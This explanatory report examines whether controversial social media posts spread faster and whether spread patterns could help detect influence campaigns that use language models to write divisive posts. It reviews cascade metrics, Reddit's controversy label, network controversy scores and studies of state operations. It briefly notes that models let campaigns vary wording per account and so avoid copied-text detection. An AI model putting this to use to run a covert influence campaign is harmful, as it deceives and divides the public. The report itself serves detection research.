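# Does controversial content spread faster online, and can that help detect AI-generated divisive campaigns?

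## How posts spread online, and the argument from controversy to detection

A social media post spreads when people share it, reply to it or vote for it, and the platform then shows it to others. Researchers call the tree of reshares or replies that grows from one original post a cascade. Some researchers have reported that divisive posts produce larger and faster-growing cascades than other posts. Influence campaigns, which are organised efforts to shift opinion or provoke conflict while hiding who is behind them, can use divisive posts, and language models can now write such posts in bulk. If divisive posts spread in a recognisable way, that pattern might help detect these campaigns.

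Much depends on what "spread" means, because the word covers rather different processes on different platforms.

### Reshares on X and comments on Reddit

When a user publishes a post on X, formerly Twitter, their followers see it in their feeds and can repost it to their own followers. Some of those people repost it again, forming a growing tree of reposts. Users also see posts from accounts they don't follow, which make up half or more of X's algorithmic "For You" feed, according to *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024).

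Outsiders rarely see the tree of reshares, because the data that platforms release credit every reshare to the original poster. If Ben reposts Ann's post and Cara reposts it after seeing Ben's repost, the data link Cara to Ann and don't show that she found the post through Ben. Researchers have to guess the missing links, and their guesses greatly affect the resulting tree. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt about 28,000 Twitter cascades under several sets of assumptions, varying the weight given to accounts with many followers and to accounts that had reposted recently. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, less than a fifth of the links found in either of two versions of the same cascade appeared in both. Giving more weight to recent reposters produced deeper trees. The number and timing of reposts are the same in every version, so counts and speeds are more reliable than shapes.

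Reddit has no comparable chain of followers. Its users mainly follow subreddits, which are communities devoted to a topic, rather than individuals (Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu, 2025, *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Within a subreddit, anyone can submit a post, comment on it, or reply to another comment, so discussions branch. Users also vote posts and comments up or down, and these votes help determine how prominently Reddit displays them. The most active posts can also appear in r/popular, a feed that draws on nearly all subreddits and shows every visitor the same order.

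A Reddit post can reach a huge audience without anyone sharing it. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes for about eleven months and analysed 10,000 of them. Higher-ranked posts gained comments faster, with a steep drop below rank 80, and posts with many recent comments and votes tended to climb. These are only associations, and they run in both directions between placement and activity.

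Reddit has a kind of reshare, the crosspost, which Android Authority's *How to crosspost on Reddit* (2022) describes as taking a post from one community and posting it again in another. Such reposting seems to play a small part in how news circulates. *The role of the Big Geographic Sort in the circulation of misinformation* (2022), a study of news links among American Reddit users, found that 74.8% of reputable articles were posted by only one user, and 86.7% by at most two. One likely reason is that moderators discourage duplicates.

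On Reddit, researchers usually study the comment tree. In *Characterizing Conversation Patterns in Reddit*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2015) collected about 700,000 threads from the 100 subreddits with the most subscribers. They made the original post the root of each tree and linked every comment to the message it answered. Reddit's data identify each comment's parent, so researchers don't have to guess these links.

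But in a reshare cascade, a link from Ben to Cara is supposed to mean that Cara got the post from Ben, while in a comment tree it means that Cara replied to Ben. She probably found Ann's post in a feed, and would have found it there even if Ben hadn't commented. *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads* (2012) makes the same distinction. Diffusion research says that people "adopt" whatever is spreading, and in a thread, adopting means taking part in the conversation. A comment tree therefore records participation rather than transmission from person to person. Two users who argue for fifty replies produce a long chain without bringing in anyone new. Choi and colleagues found that the large and deeply branching trees often came from a small share of users who kept replying to one another.

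### Measuring a cascade

The same measures apply to both sorts of tree, with different contents.

| Measure | Reshare cascade | Comment tree |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of reshares | Number of comments |
| Reach | Distinct people who saw the post, or who reshared it where views are not public | Distinct people who commented, where views are not public |
| Speed | For example, time to the first 100 reshares | For example, time to the first 100 comments |
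| Depth | Longest chain of reshares from the original post | Longest chain of replies from the original post |
| Breadth | Largest number of reshares at any one depth | Largest number of comments at any one depth |
| Structural virality | Average distance between all pairs of points | Average distance between all pairs of points |

A post's reach, the number of people who see it, can be far larger than its size, the number who share it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed posts on X to which users had attached fact-checking notes. They estimated that without the notes these posts would have averaged 2.89 million views and 2,234 reposts two days later, or roughly 1,300 views per repost. A view count can include the same person more than once, so the number of people who saw each post may be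 lower. An older study of protest messages, *Diffusion Dynamics with Changing Network Composition* (2013), counted "active spreaders", who sent a message, separately from "listeners", whose contacts had sent one.

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) use "reached" loosely, to count the users who took part in a rumour's retweet cascade rather than everyone who saw it. They measure speed as the time a cascade takes to reach a given number of users or a given depth. By that measure, true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 users.

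On Reddit, Choi and colleagues measured a different quantity, which they call responsiveness. They inverted the delay between each comment and the message it answers, then averaged the results over the comment tree. Two people replying to each other within seconds can therefore give a thread a high score even if hardly anyone else comments. *Online propagation of emotions* (2025) measures duration, which is different again. It defines the lifetime of a cascade as the time from the original tweet to the last retweet, so a post can gain nearly all of its reshares in an hour and still have a lifetime of weeks.

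Structural virality needs more explanation. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* to separate two ways of becoming popular. In a broadcast, many people take the content directly from one source. In viral spread, each person passes it to a few others over many generations. Depth alone is a poor guide, since one long branch hanging off an enormous broadcast makes the whole cascade look deep. Average distance from the root fails in another case: if a post travels down a long chain and a celebrity at the far end then broadcasts it, nearly everyone is far from the root, although one account did almost all the work. So Goel and colleagues averaged over every pair of points in the tree:

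ν(T) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here T is the tree, n is the number of points in it (the original post included), and dᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest path between points i and j. The double sum and the divisor n(n − 1) both count each pair twice, once in each direction, so the result is the average distance between two points in the tree.

An original post and four reshares make ten pairs. In a star, all four reshares come directly from the original. The four pairs that include the original are at distance 1, and the six pairs of reshares are at distance 2 because the path between them runs through the original. The distances add up to 4 + 12 = 16, so the score, which is the average distance, is 16 / 10 = 1.6. In a chain, each person reshares from the one before. Four pairs are then at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. These distances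 add up to 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the score is 20 / 10 = 2.0.

The gap between stars and chains widens quickly with size. A star of n points scores 2 − 2/n, which approaches but never reaches 2, while a chain scores (n + 1)/3. At 100 points, the star scores 1.98 and the chain about 33.7. A broadcast to thousands of people scores practically the same as a chain of five, so a score means little unless the size of the cascade is also known. For example, Choi and colleagues report an average of 2.09 for Reddit threads, but nearly three quarters of their trees had fewer than ten points, and at that size even a pure chain cannot score above 3.4.

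Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion cascades on Twitter. Most were tiny, and only about one in 4,000 had 100 or more participants. Among these large cascades, popularity was at most weakly correlated with structural virality, at 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Even picture and video cascades of 10,000 reposts had a median structural virality below 3, which suggests that one big broadcast usually accounted for most of the audience. In a sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 participants, the most and the least structurally viral had growth curves of almost the same shape, so speed did not indicate structure either.

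Several of the other measures are correlated. A cascade of ten reshares cannot be twenty levels deep, and one with thousands has more chances to be deep, broad and quick to reach any given threshold. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, warn that a difference in one property may therefore only reflect a difference in another. Their remedy is size matching, which compares only cascades of equal size. If one class of posts still has deeper cascades, size cannot be the explanation.

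### Influence campaigns and language models

An influence campaign works through controlled accounts, which may be run by software, a language model or a paid person. A campaign to inflame a quarrel over immigration might use fifty accounts, some posing as supporters and some as opponents, and its organisers need not care which side wins. Before language models, organisers had to pay people to write the posts or reuse the same text across many accounts, which is among the easier signs of coordination to spot. A language model largely removes the need to choose, because it can write a separate version of a message for each account, in the idiom of the community that account has joined. It can also answer people who argue back. It does not by itself give the accounts a history, an audience or a high ranking. Investigators who used to look for copied wording therefore have a reason to look at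 evidence outside the text, such as how posts spread.

### The argument

The finding that prompts the idea comes from Jasser, Scheinert and colleagues (2020), in *Controversial information spreads faster and further in Reddit*. They compared comment threads that had drawn an early comment with Reddit's "controversial" label, which marks a near-even split of votes, with threads that had not. The first group tended to have more comments and more participants. "Further" in their title therefore refers to larger comment trees, not to posts travelling from person to person. Jasser and colleagues suggest that accounts in search of influence could exploit the effect, and that it may help to explain how disinformation spreads. They did not study campaigns or machine-written posts, and they did not propose a detector. Getting from their result to one takes six premises:

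- (A) Divisive campaign posts are controversial in the sense that the studies measure.
- (B) Controversial posts spread faster and further than other posts.
- (C) Disagreement causes this, and does so across platforms.
- (D) Posts written by language models behave in the same way as posts written by people.
- (E) Controlled accounts leave the pattern recognisable.
- (F) The pattern separates campaigns from genuine disputes.

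Therefore the way posts spread helps to detect campaigns.

Premise A links controversy and divisiveness, which are easy to confuse. A post is controversial when it gets both substantial approval and substantial disapproval from the people who see it. It is divisive when it sets one social or political group against another. An attack on immigrants in a forum whose members all dislike immigrants is divisive, but it may get only upvotes and so not be controversial.

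B is a claim about averages, so the evidence for it has to come from comparing cascades. C adds a causal claim. If prominent placement brings a post more comments and also more upvotes and downvotes, controversial posts would have bigger threads even if disagreement did nothing to enlarge them, and a campaign that stirred up disagreement would not spread faster as a result. C also depends on a result about comment trees on Reddit applying to reshares on X, where people who dislike a post may well argue in the replies without resharing it.

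D narrows the argument from posts in general to posts that a model wrote. Readers might find these posts duller or more provoking than human ones, and either would change the pattern. E concerns what the campaign does after posting. Its accounts can vote, comment and reshare, so the campaign itself may produce part of the cascade an investigator measures. That activity could make the pattern easier or harder to detect.

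Together, A to E would establish that campaign posts tend to spread unusually fast and far. An investigator with a large and representative collection of known campaign posts could test that directly and skip most of these steps. F would still be necessary, because the many people who sincerely disagree about a war or an election also produce fast, crowded threads. A pattern of spread is evidence of a campaign only if it is more common among campaign posts than among genuine disputes. How much it then raises the probability of a campaign depends on the base rate, the share of all examined posts that belong to a campaign.

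## What makes a post controversial, and how that differs from divisive or hateful

Under premise A, divisive campaign posts are also controversial. On Reddit, votes determine whether a post is controversial. *Something's Brewing!* (Hessel and Lee, 2019) defines controversial posts as those that "split the preferences of a community", regardless of topic.

Whether a post is divisive, by contrast, depends on its content. Hateful posts are divisive posts that attack people for their religion, ethnicity, sexuality or a similar trait. A neutral post attacks no group and takes no side in a dispute. A reader can judge from the post alone whether it is divisive, hateful or neutral, but cannot tell whether it is controversial without knowing who saw it and how they reacted.

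### Reddit's label and its sort by controversy

Reddit labels a comment controversial if the comment meets two conditions:

- It has at least seven votes, counting upvotes and downvotes together.
- Between 40% and 60% of those votes are upvotes.

A comment with 4 upvotes and 3 downvotes is labeled controversial because it has seven votes and 57% of them are upvotes. So is a comment with 520 upvotes and 480 downvotes, where 52% are upvotes. A comment with 960 upvotes is not, despite its 40 downvotes, because 96% of its votes are upvotes.

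The label applies equally to a split of seven votes and a split of a thousand, but the smaller split is much weaker evidence. Suppose 70% of a community would approve of a comment, and the voters are a random sample of that community. With seven votes, there is about a 32% chance of a 4–3 split either way, which is enough for the label. With a thousand votes, the result would almost never fall within the 40–60% band. If the community is instead split in half, a seven-vote comment gets the label only 55% of the time. One more upvote on a 4–3 comment would make it 5–3, or 62.5%, and remove the label.

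Reddit also lets users sort by controversy, which relies on a separate formula. The programmer blairanderson (2014), in *Reddit Algorithm in Ruby*, reproduced the relevant file of Reddit's published source code. For u upvotes and d downvotes, the score is:

controversy = (u + d)^(smaller of u and d ÷ larger of u and d)

If either count is zero, the score is zero. The exponent is 1 for an even split and approaches 0 as the votes become more lopsided. An evenly split item therefore has a score equal to its total number of votes, and a very lopsided one scores little more than 1.

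| Upvotes | Downvotes | Share of upvotes | Label? | Sort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 57% | Yes | 4.3 |
| 520 | 480 | 52% | Yes | 588 |
| 700 | 300 | 70% | No | 19.3 |
| 960 | 40 | 96% | No | 1.3 |

The comment with 700 upvotes ranks well above the 4–3 comment in the sort, yet only the 4–3 comment has the label. Studies that use the label can therefore classify the same material differently from studies that use the sort. Reddit may also have changed the formula since 2014. Hessel and Lee asked the company how it defines controversy but got no details.

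Neither measure reflects why people voted. Suppose the comment with 960 upvotes calls supporters of a rival party traitors, in a forum where almost everyone opposes that party. It would be divisive but not controversial. The comment with 520 upvotes might be a pun that half its readers find tiresome, which would make it controversial but harmless. In the Reddit study that prompted the argument, the largest thread in the controversial group was about a computer giveaway.

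### What readers vote down

Guimarães and Weikum (2021), in *X-Posts Explained*, studied badly received comments from 2016 and 2017 in four subreddits (Politics, World News, Relationships and Soccer). They called a comment an "X-post" if it had Reddit's controversial label or if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was −4 or lower, low enough for Reddit to hide it by default. They sampled one chain of at least five comments from each comment tree and trained a classifier to predict from the first four whether an X-post would appear later in the chain.

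The classifier did moderately well, with F1 scores from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of cases the classifier found. Guimarães and Weikum balanced the data so that chains with and without a later X-post were equally common. X-posts are rarer in ordinary threads, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false.

The best predictor of an X-post in every subreddit and year was an earlier X-post in the same chain. The next most consistent predictor was topic. The more closely the comments resembled the one that opened the chain, the less likely an X-post was to follow. Palestinians were mentioned far more often in World News chains with X-posts than in trees without them, and the same was true of Ronaldo in Soccer. In Relationships, names made little difference.

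Guimarães and Weikum conclude that strong language plays no major role and that these comments do not come from troll-like behaviour. Their results for tone are a little more mixed, because in Soccer a high share of neutrally worded comments was the strongest sign that no X-post would follow.

A more serious problem is that X-posts include both comments that split their readers and comments that nearly all readers rejected. The two groups overlap little. In Politics in 2016, 150,456 comments had the label and 95,841 had scores of −4 or lower, but only 19,574 met both conditions, as a comment with 20 upvotes and 24 downvotes would. Across the four subreddits and two years, only 10% to 23% of the heavily downvoted comments also had the label. The finding about off-topic remarks may therefore partly describe what gets a comment heavily downvoted rather than what divides a community.

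### "Not controversial" does not mean neutral

These counts matter when comparing labelled and unlabelled material. The unlabelled group includes most comments that readers firmly rejected, along with comments that nearly everyone liked, comments with a 70–30 split, and comments with fewer than seven votes. A vicious attack on a minority can go unlabelled because readers in its forum overwhelmingly upvoted or downvoted it. So if labelled threads grow larger than unlabelled ones, that doesn't show that divisive posts outperform neutral ones.

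The seven-vote minimum also tilts the comparison towards busier threads, because comments that hardly anyone saw can't get the label.

In the study by Jasser and colleagues, the "controversial" label applied to an early comment, so the original post may have been popular with everyone. A campaign's post could therefore start a "controversial" thread without being controversial itself.

Hessel and Lee built a cleaner comparison, using posts with at least 30 comments from six subreddits. Reddit adds random noise to its vote figures to hinder manipulation, so they requested each post's percentage of upvotes ten times, averaged the results and dropped posts whose figures were unstable. They also dropped the few posts with less than 50% upvotes. They then compared the quarter of posts with the lowest percentages to the quarter with the highest.

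Hessel and Lee's controversial groups averaged 66% to 72% upvotes, depending on the subreddit, and their non-controversial groups averaged 90% to 93%. A post with 70% upvotes would fail the 40–60% test that Reddit applies to comments, so "controversial" means something weaker here. The comparison group consists of well-liked posts rather than ignored ones, and may include popular attacks on outsiders. Their classification closely matched Reddit's own controversy ranking in the six subreddits, none of them political. They left out some communities where the match was poorer, including PoliticalDiscussion.

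### Whether a discussion splits into two camps

Most platforms do not publish downvotes, so researchers there need another measure. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, looked at who endorses whom on Twitter. Their method has three stages:

1. They start from a hashtag, add the 20 most similar ones, and collect the tweets that contain any of them. In the main version, they link two users if there are at least two retweets between them with the same hashtag. They treat this as a sign of agreement, having found a single retweet too unreliable.
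2. A standard algorithm divides the network into two groups, X and Y, with few links between them. It always produces two groups, whether or not the discussion has two sides.
3. They measure how separate the groups are. A simulated walk starts from a random user in one of the groups, follows links at random, and stops on reaching one of the best-connected users in either group.

The resulting score is called random walk controversy, or RWC:

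RWC = P_XX × P_YY − P_YX × P_XY

Here P_YX is the probability that a walk started in group Y, given that it ended in group X, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If 90% of the walks ending in each group also started there, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. If only half did, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, and knowing which group people are in doesn't help predict who endorses whom.

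Garimella and colleagues tested the RWC score on ten hashtags they had chosen as controversial, such as one about a beef ban in India, and ten they had chosen as uncontroversial, such as one for Mother's Day. RWC separated the two sets better than the other network measures they tried. Measures based on the words in the tweets did not separate them reliably, although sentiment varied more in the controversial topics.

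They then applied RWC to 924 trending hashtags from the summer of 2015, and most scored around zero. The hashtag for National Fried Chicken Day, on which meat eaters argued with vegetarians, scored 0.393. A hashtag about the burning of predominantly Black churches scored 0.332, and one for a football match scored 0.314. A high score indicates two camps, but they may be arguing about something trivial.

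Vote-based and network-based measures can produce opposite results for the same dispute. Suppose supporters and opponents of immigration each see and retweet only their own side's posts. The people who see each attack would approve of it, so a vote-based measure would find no controversy. The retweet network would still split into two camps, so its RWC score would be high. In that respect, RWC is closer to measuring divisiveness than Reddit's label is. But RWC gives one score to a whole topic, so if a campaign joins an existing quarrel over immigration, RWC cannot distinguish the campaign's posts from everyone else's.

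### Contentious subjects and toxic language

Some researchers define controversy by subject instead. In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) had a model learn from human ratings of about 3,500 Wikipedia topics, which recorded whether people would be likely to argue about each one. They applied the model to about 1.4 million posts from 50 subreddits, each with at least five comments. They also measured toxicity, meaning insults, profanity, personal attacks and bigoted terms, in the posts and in a sample of up to ten direct comments on each.

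About 8% of the posts were toxic and 53% drew at least one toxic comment, but only 6% were in both groups. So nearly nine in ten of the posts that drew toxic comments were not toxic themselves. The model's contentiousness ratings correlated more strongly with the toxicity of the replies (0.48) than with the toxicity of the posts (0.26).

Highly controversial posts did not always draw toxic replies. One user asked whether abortion should be limited after 12 to 15 weeks and called this a reasonable compromise. The post ranked in the 96th percentile for controversy but only the 39th for toxic replies. Seckin and colleagues found similar cases on student loans, marijuana and climate change. A filter for toxic language would miss much of this material, so it would also miss a campaign that provokes arguments by asking polite questions.

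### What seven influence campaigns posted

What campaigns post also matters for premise A. In *Manufactured Divisiveness*, Ferrara (2026) examined 25.08 million tweets from 8,275 accounts in seven state-attributed operations, using an archive that Twitter released. Ferrara first selected candidate tweets using hostile cue words and likely targets. A language model then assessed 40,464 pairings of a tweet with a possible target, once with a permissive prompt and once with a strict one. Ferrara kept the 5,457 posts that the model flagged under both prompts as hostile or divisive attacks on an out-group.

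On a test sample of 100 items, this procedure agreed with human judgement at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A fixed rule then sorted the hostile posts, mainly by target:

- 50.1% were identity attacks, aimed at people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, gender or sexuality.
- 30.4% were partisan attacks on parties, ideologies, their supporters or named politicians.
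- 19.5% were geopolitical attacks on states, regimes or foreign policies.

Ferrara's definitions count only identity attacks as hate, so a study that reported all 5,457 hostile posts as hate would overstate the amount of hate about twofold. Of the hostile posts, 18.7% attacked an identity and also dehumanised people or called for their exclusion or harm. The share that attacked an identity ranged from 45.1% to 66.9% when Ferrara tried alternative ways of treating ambiguous targets, such as immigrants and national groups.

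The operations differed greatly from one another:

| Operation, by Ferrara's label | Identity | Partisan | Geopolitical |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU-op (Russia; anti-Muslim and American wedge issues) | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| IRA (Russia; American partisan politics) | 60.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| IR-op-A (Iran; against Israel and Saudi Arabia) | 32.0% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| IR-op-B (Iran; geopolitics and South Asia) | 29.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
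| VE-op-A (Venezuela; domestic, in Spanish) | 3.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| VE-op-B (Venezuela; aimed at the US, in English) | 22.5% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| BD-op (domestic, in Bengali) | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% |

BD-op had only eleven accounts and a few dozen hostile posts, so its even split means little. The other six come from just three countries, and the pattern may only reflect who each government was in dispute with.

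Ferrara calls what these operations all produce "manufactured divisiveness", but some of the geopolitical posts fit the term only loosely. A post attacking a foreign government divides readers only if some of them side with that government or with people it represents. If none do, the post may unite them.

These percentages cover only hostile posts, which may be a small part of what a campaign publishes. Ferrara ran the same procedure on tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose accounts earlier researchers had sorted by role. Among tweets preselected for hostile cues, the procedure confirmed hostility in 5.4% to 16.7% of those from the four provocateur roles, 1.1% of those from accounts posing as news feeds, and none of the 14 from commercial accounts. A detector that looks only for divisive posts would miss much of such an operation.

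Experts often disagreed about where the boundaries lie. Three experts independently judged 102 posts chosen to include many borderline cases. They were unanimous on 63%, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.50 on the kappa scale. One flagged 30 posts and another flagged 42. None of the nineteen language models Ferrara tried agreed with the majority verdict at more than 0.601. In a separate test on 110 items, the rule that sorts posts by target agreed with an expert at 0.52. On a harder subset of those items, two experts agreed with each other at only 0.44. The broad contrasts between operations are much larger than this uncertainty, but differences of a few percentage points are too small to interpret.

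### Which campaign posts would get the label

Ferrara's categories describe targets, and the study did not measure how readers responded. A partisan attack may well get Reddit's "controversial" label if supporters of both parties read it and vote in similar numbers. It would not get the label among like-minded readers, who would mostly upvote it, or in a community that despises the message, where it would get mostly downvotes.

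Whether a comment gets the controversial label also depends on how likely each side is to vote. Suppose 80% of readers agree with a hostile comment. If everyone is equally likely to vote, it gets 80% upvotes and no label. If the 20% who disagree are four times as likely to vote, the two sides cast equal numbers of votes and the comment gets the label.

Campaigns also have some choice of audience. Ferrara found that the Internet Research Agency's right-wing personas directed 60.8% of their identity attacks at Muslims and 24.3% at immigrants. This fits content written for readers who already disliked those groups and had little reason to vote it down. A campaign's most successful posts may be among the least controversial if it aims to harden one side's hostility, but the controversial label is more likely to detect posts meant to cause open conflict inside a mixed community.

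Premise A therefore holds for contentious posts that reach a mixed audience and attract enough votes from both sides. It fails for attacks that please a sympathetic forum, abuse that nearly everyone rejects, attacks on a foreign state with no local defenders, and any post with fewer than seven votes. The label would also apply to many harmless posts, including unpopular jokes and arguments about footballers.

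## What the Reddit studies found

The Reddit studies use comment trees to test premise B, that controversial posts spread faster and further than others. They count comments and commenters, not how many people saw a post.

### What Jasser and colleagues measured

Jasser and colleagues used a collection of more than 36 million Reddit comments on posts related to cybersecurity. It came from a programme for simulating online behaviour, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Their comparison went as follows:

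1. They kept every post with at least 100 comments. That left 47,940 posts with over 17 million comments, or roughly 355 comments each.
2. They found the moment when activity in each thread peaked, and called the period from the first comment to that peak the growth stage.
3. They searched the growth stage for direct replies to the post with Reddit's "controversial" label, which marks a near-even split of at least seven votes. A single labelled reply made the whole thread controversial.
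4. This gave them 23,101 controversial threads and 24,839 others.

The other 24,839 were not free of controversy, since a labelled comment did not count if it replied to another comment or came after the peak.

Jasser and colleagues then plotted the share of threads in each group that exceeded any given size. The controversial threads tended to be larger, and the difference was clearest among the largest threads. The biggest controversial thread had about 60,000 comments, while no thread in the other group exceeded 25,000. Controversial threads also had higher peaks of activity and a larger number of different commenters.

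Jasser and colleagues also drew a network for each thread, linking people who had commented on one another's comments, and looked for a tightly connected core. They repeatedly removed everyone with fewer than k links until each remaining person had at least k links to others who remained, using the highest k that left anyone in the network. The cores of controversial threads contained more people. They also contained more people who had written labelled comments, but this is partly because a thread needed a labelled comment to be in the controversial group.

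The word "faster" in their title is based mainly on the first 24 hours, when the networks of controversial threads gained more links and larger cores. This early growth is hard to separate from a thread's final size. Suppose two threads always have the same share of their final comments at the same age, with 10% arriving in the first hour, but one ends with 1,000 comments and the other with 500. After an hour the larger thread has 100 comments and the smaller one has 50, so the larger thread gets more comments per hour and reaches its hundredth comment sooner.

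Finally, Jasser and colleagues divided the growth stage into the first quarter, the second quarter and the second half, and grouped controversial threads by the period that held most of their labelled comments. Threads with most of their labelled comments in the first quarter grew largest. They took this as a sign that early controversy helps a post spread further.

The posts are an odd basis for conclusions about divisive campaigns. Nearly two thirds came from two subreddits, pcmasterrace (20,877 posts), for PC gaming enthusiasts, and android (9,599 posts), about the phone operating system. The 60,000-comment thread was the computer giveaway mentioned earlier, and its labelled replies included pleas to win. The largest thread in the other group, with about 23,000 comments, was also a computer giveaway. The prizes are a more obvious explanation than disagreement for the size of both threads.

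Pooling the subreddits is also a problem because they had different shares of controversial threads, about 41% in pcmasterrace and 57% in android. If threads in one subreddit are usually larger for reasons unrelated to controversy, the pooled comparison will include that difference. Jasser and colleagues describe controversial and non-controversial threads as almost equally distributed across subreddits, but they do not report results for each subreddit.

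### The university's press release

According to a press release from the University of Central Florida, where three of the four authors worked, nearly twice as many people saw the controversial posts, which also spread nearly twice as fast. The text of the paper gives neither ratio. Someone may have estimated them from the graphs, but those show comments, commenters and links between commenters, not how many people saw the posts.

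The release also reports more than 60,000 comments in total for the controversial posts and fewer than 25,000 for the others. Those totals are impossible, because each of the 23,101 controversial posts had at least 100 comments, so together they had at least 2.3 million, and the other group had at least 2.5 million. The release gives the comment count of the largest single thread in each group as the group's total. A reader who trusted these figures would conclude that controversy more than doubles the number of comments, when the figures only compare two giveaway threads.

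### Larger threads have more chances to get the label

A more basic problem is the rule that one labelled reply is enough. A thread with many early replies has more chances to contain a labelled one than a thread with few. If each early reply has a probability p of getting the label, independently of the rest, then the probability that a thread with n early replies contains at least one labelled reply is:

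P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 2% chance of being labeled controversial, about 33% of threads with 20 replies would have at least one labeled reply (1 − 0.98²⁰) and so count as controversial. With 200 replies, about 98% would.

| Early replies | Label rate 1% | Label rate 2% | Label rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 200 | 87% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

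This calculation produces a large difference between the groups even though it assumes controversy has no effect on growth. If each early reply had a 2% chance of being labelled controversial, and one labelled reply made a thread controversial, then about 332 of 1,000 threads with 20 early replies would count as controversial, compared with 982 of 1,000 threads with 200. The controversial threads would average about 155 early replies, roughly six times the average of about 25 for the rest.

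A rate of 2% is realistic. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Anger Breeds Controversy*, found that 3% of comments in 90 popular subreddits had the label on average, with a range from 0.3% to 9.7%. Those figures cover all comments, whereas Jasser and colleagues looked only at early direct replies. As a rough check, if every thread had the same number of early direct replies and 2% of them got the label, about 33 per thread would be enough to make 48% of the threads controversial, the share Jasser and colleagues found. Thirty-three does not seem many for threads that averaged 355 comments.

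The formula is only an approximation. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) examined 600 Reddit posts with 108,014 comments and reported that scores fall sharply with a comment's position in the thread, which it attributed to early comments being more visible. The 150th reply is therefore less likely than the fifth to attract seven votes. Labels probably also cluster in some threads, because some subjects split opinion more than others. Both effects would make the real increase with size less steep than in the table. But a busy thread has more voters, which helps each reply reach the seven-vote minimum and makes the increase steeper.

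Jasser and colleagues also knew when each reply was posted but not when its votes became evenly split, and Reddit does not publish the times of votes. A reply from the first ten minutes might have been labelled controversial only the next day, because of votes from people drawn in by the thread's popularity, in which case the growth caused the label. The same applies to the result about the first quarter of the growth stage, since the earliest replies to a post that immediately draws a crowd have many readers who might disagree about them.

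Reddit's flag may itself make threads grow. Chen and colleagues point out that it makes flagged discussions easier to find in the interface, so they get extra attention. If that effect is strong, a thread could grow after a split vote because of how Reddit displays the comment, even if the disagreement attracted nobody.

The 100-comment minimum leaves another gap, because most Reddit threads never get close to that size. If readers vote down most contentious posts before anyone discusses them, and a few survive to become huge arguments, Jasser and colleagues would have seen only those few. Someone running a campaign would also care about the posts that failed.

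Chen and colleagues also define a controversial discussion as one with at least one labelled comment. They report that their results stay qualitatively the same when they require more labelled comments. This supports their findings on the average emotional tone of discussions, but a higher threshold would not fix a comparison of size, because larger threads have more chances to reach any threshold, whether it is one labelled comment or five.

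Comparing the comments before and after a labelled comment in the same thread is a more useful way to study its effect. In most subreddits, anger rose after the labelled comment and positive emotions fell, with exceptions such as AmItheAsshole, where anger decreased. This comparison removes permanent differences between threads, but it doesn't account for how discussions normally change over time, and *AI-human hybrid conversations* reports that tone tends to deteriorate as threads develop. A similar comparison of commenting rates would need unlabelled threads of the same age to show how activity would normally have changed.

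### When readers disagree about the post itself

Hessel and Lee classified each post by its own percentage of upvotes, so a longer thread did not give a post extra chances to count as controversial. Contrary to Jasser and colleagues' result on size, they found that posts with a higher percentage of upvotes tended to have more comments. They attribute this to Reddit showing well-liked posts to more people. Quite a few posts still attracted a lot of discussion despite a low percentage.

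The two results are compatible because the same popular post could support both. For example, a post that 95% of voters like might rise up the page and draw 800 comments, including an early joke that splits readers. Hessel and Lee would put the post in their non-controversial group, while Jasser and colleagues would count its thread as controversial.

Hessel and Lee then tested whether a classifier could tell controversial posts from well-liked ones. They used more than 15,000 threads, split evenly between the two classes in every subreddit, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first versions of the classifier used the post's text and time of posting, and later versions added the early comments.

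To check whether these classifiers were just learning to recognise popular posts, Hessel and Lee trained another set to predict whether a post would end up with more comments than the median. These predictors were given the first three hours of discussion. Hessel and Lee also tested an "oracle" that was given the correct answer for each post. They then used the predictors and the oracle to guess which posts were controversial. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

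| Subreddit | Post text | Post text and time | Predicted popularity | Actual popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskMen | 63.9 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 65.8 |
| AskWomen | 64.0 | 65.4 | 55.2 | 67.0 |
| Fitness | 64.7 | 65.5 | 60.1 | 70.3 |
| LifeProTips | 65.8 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 68.1 |
| personalfinance | 65.6 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 64.0 |
| relationships | 67.7 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 63.3 |

The popularity predictors did little better than guessing in most subreddits, and worse in every subreddit than a classifier that used only the post. Hessel and Lee conclude that predictors of controversy and predictors of popularity learn "disjoint patterns".

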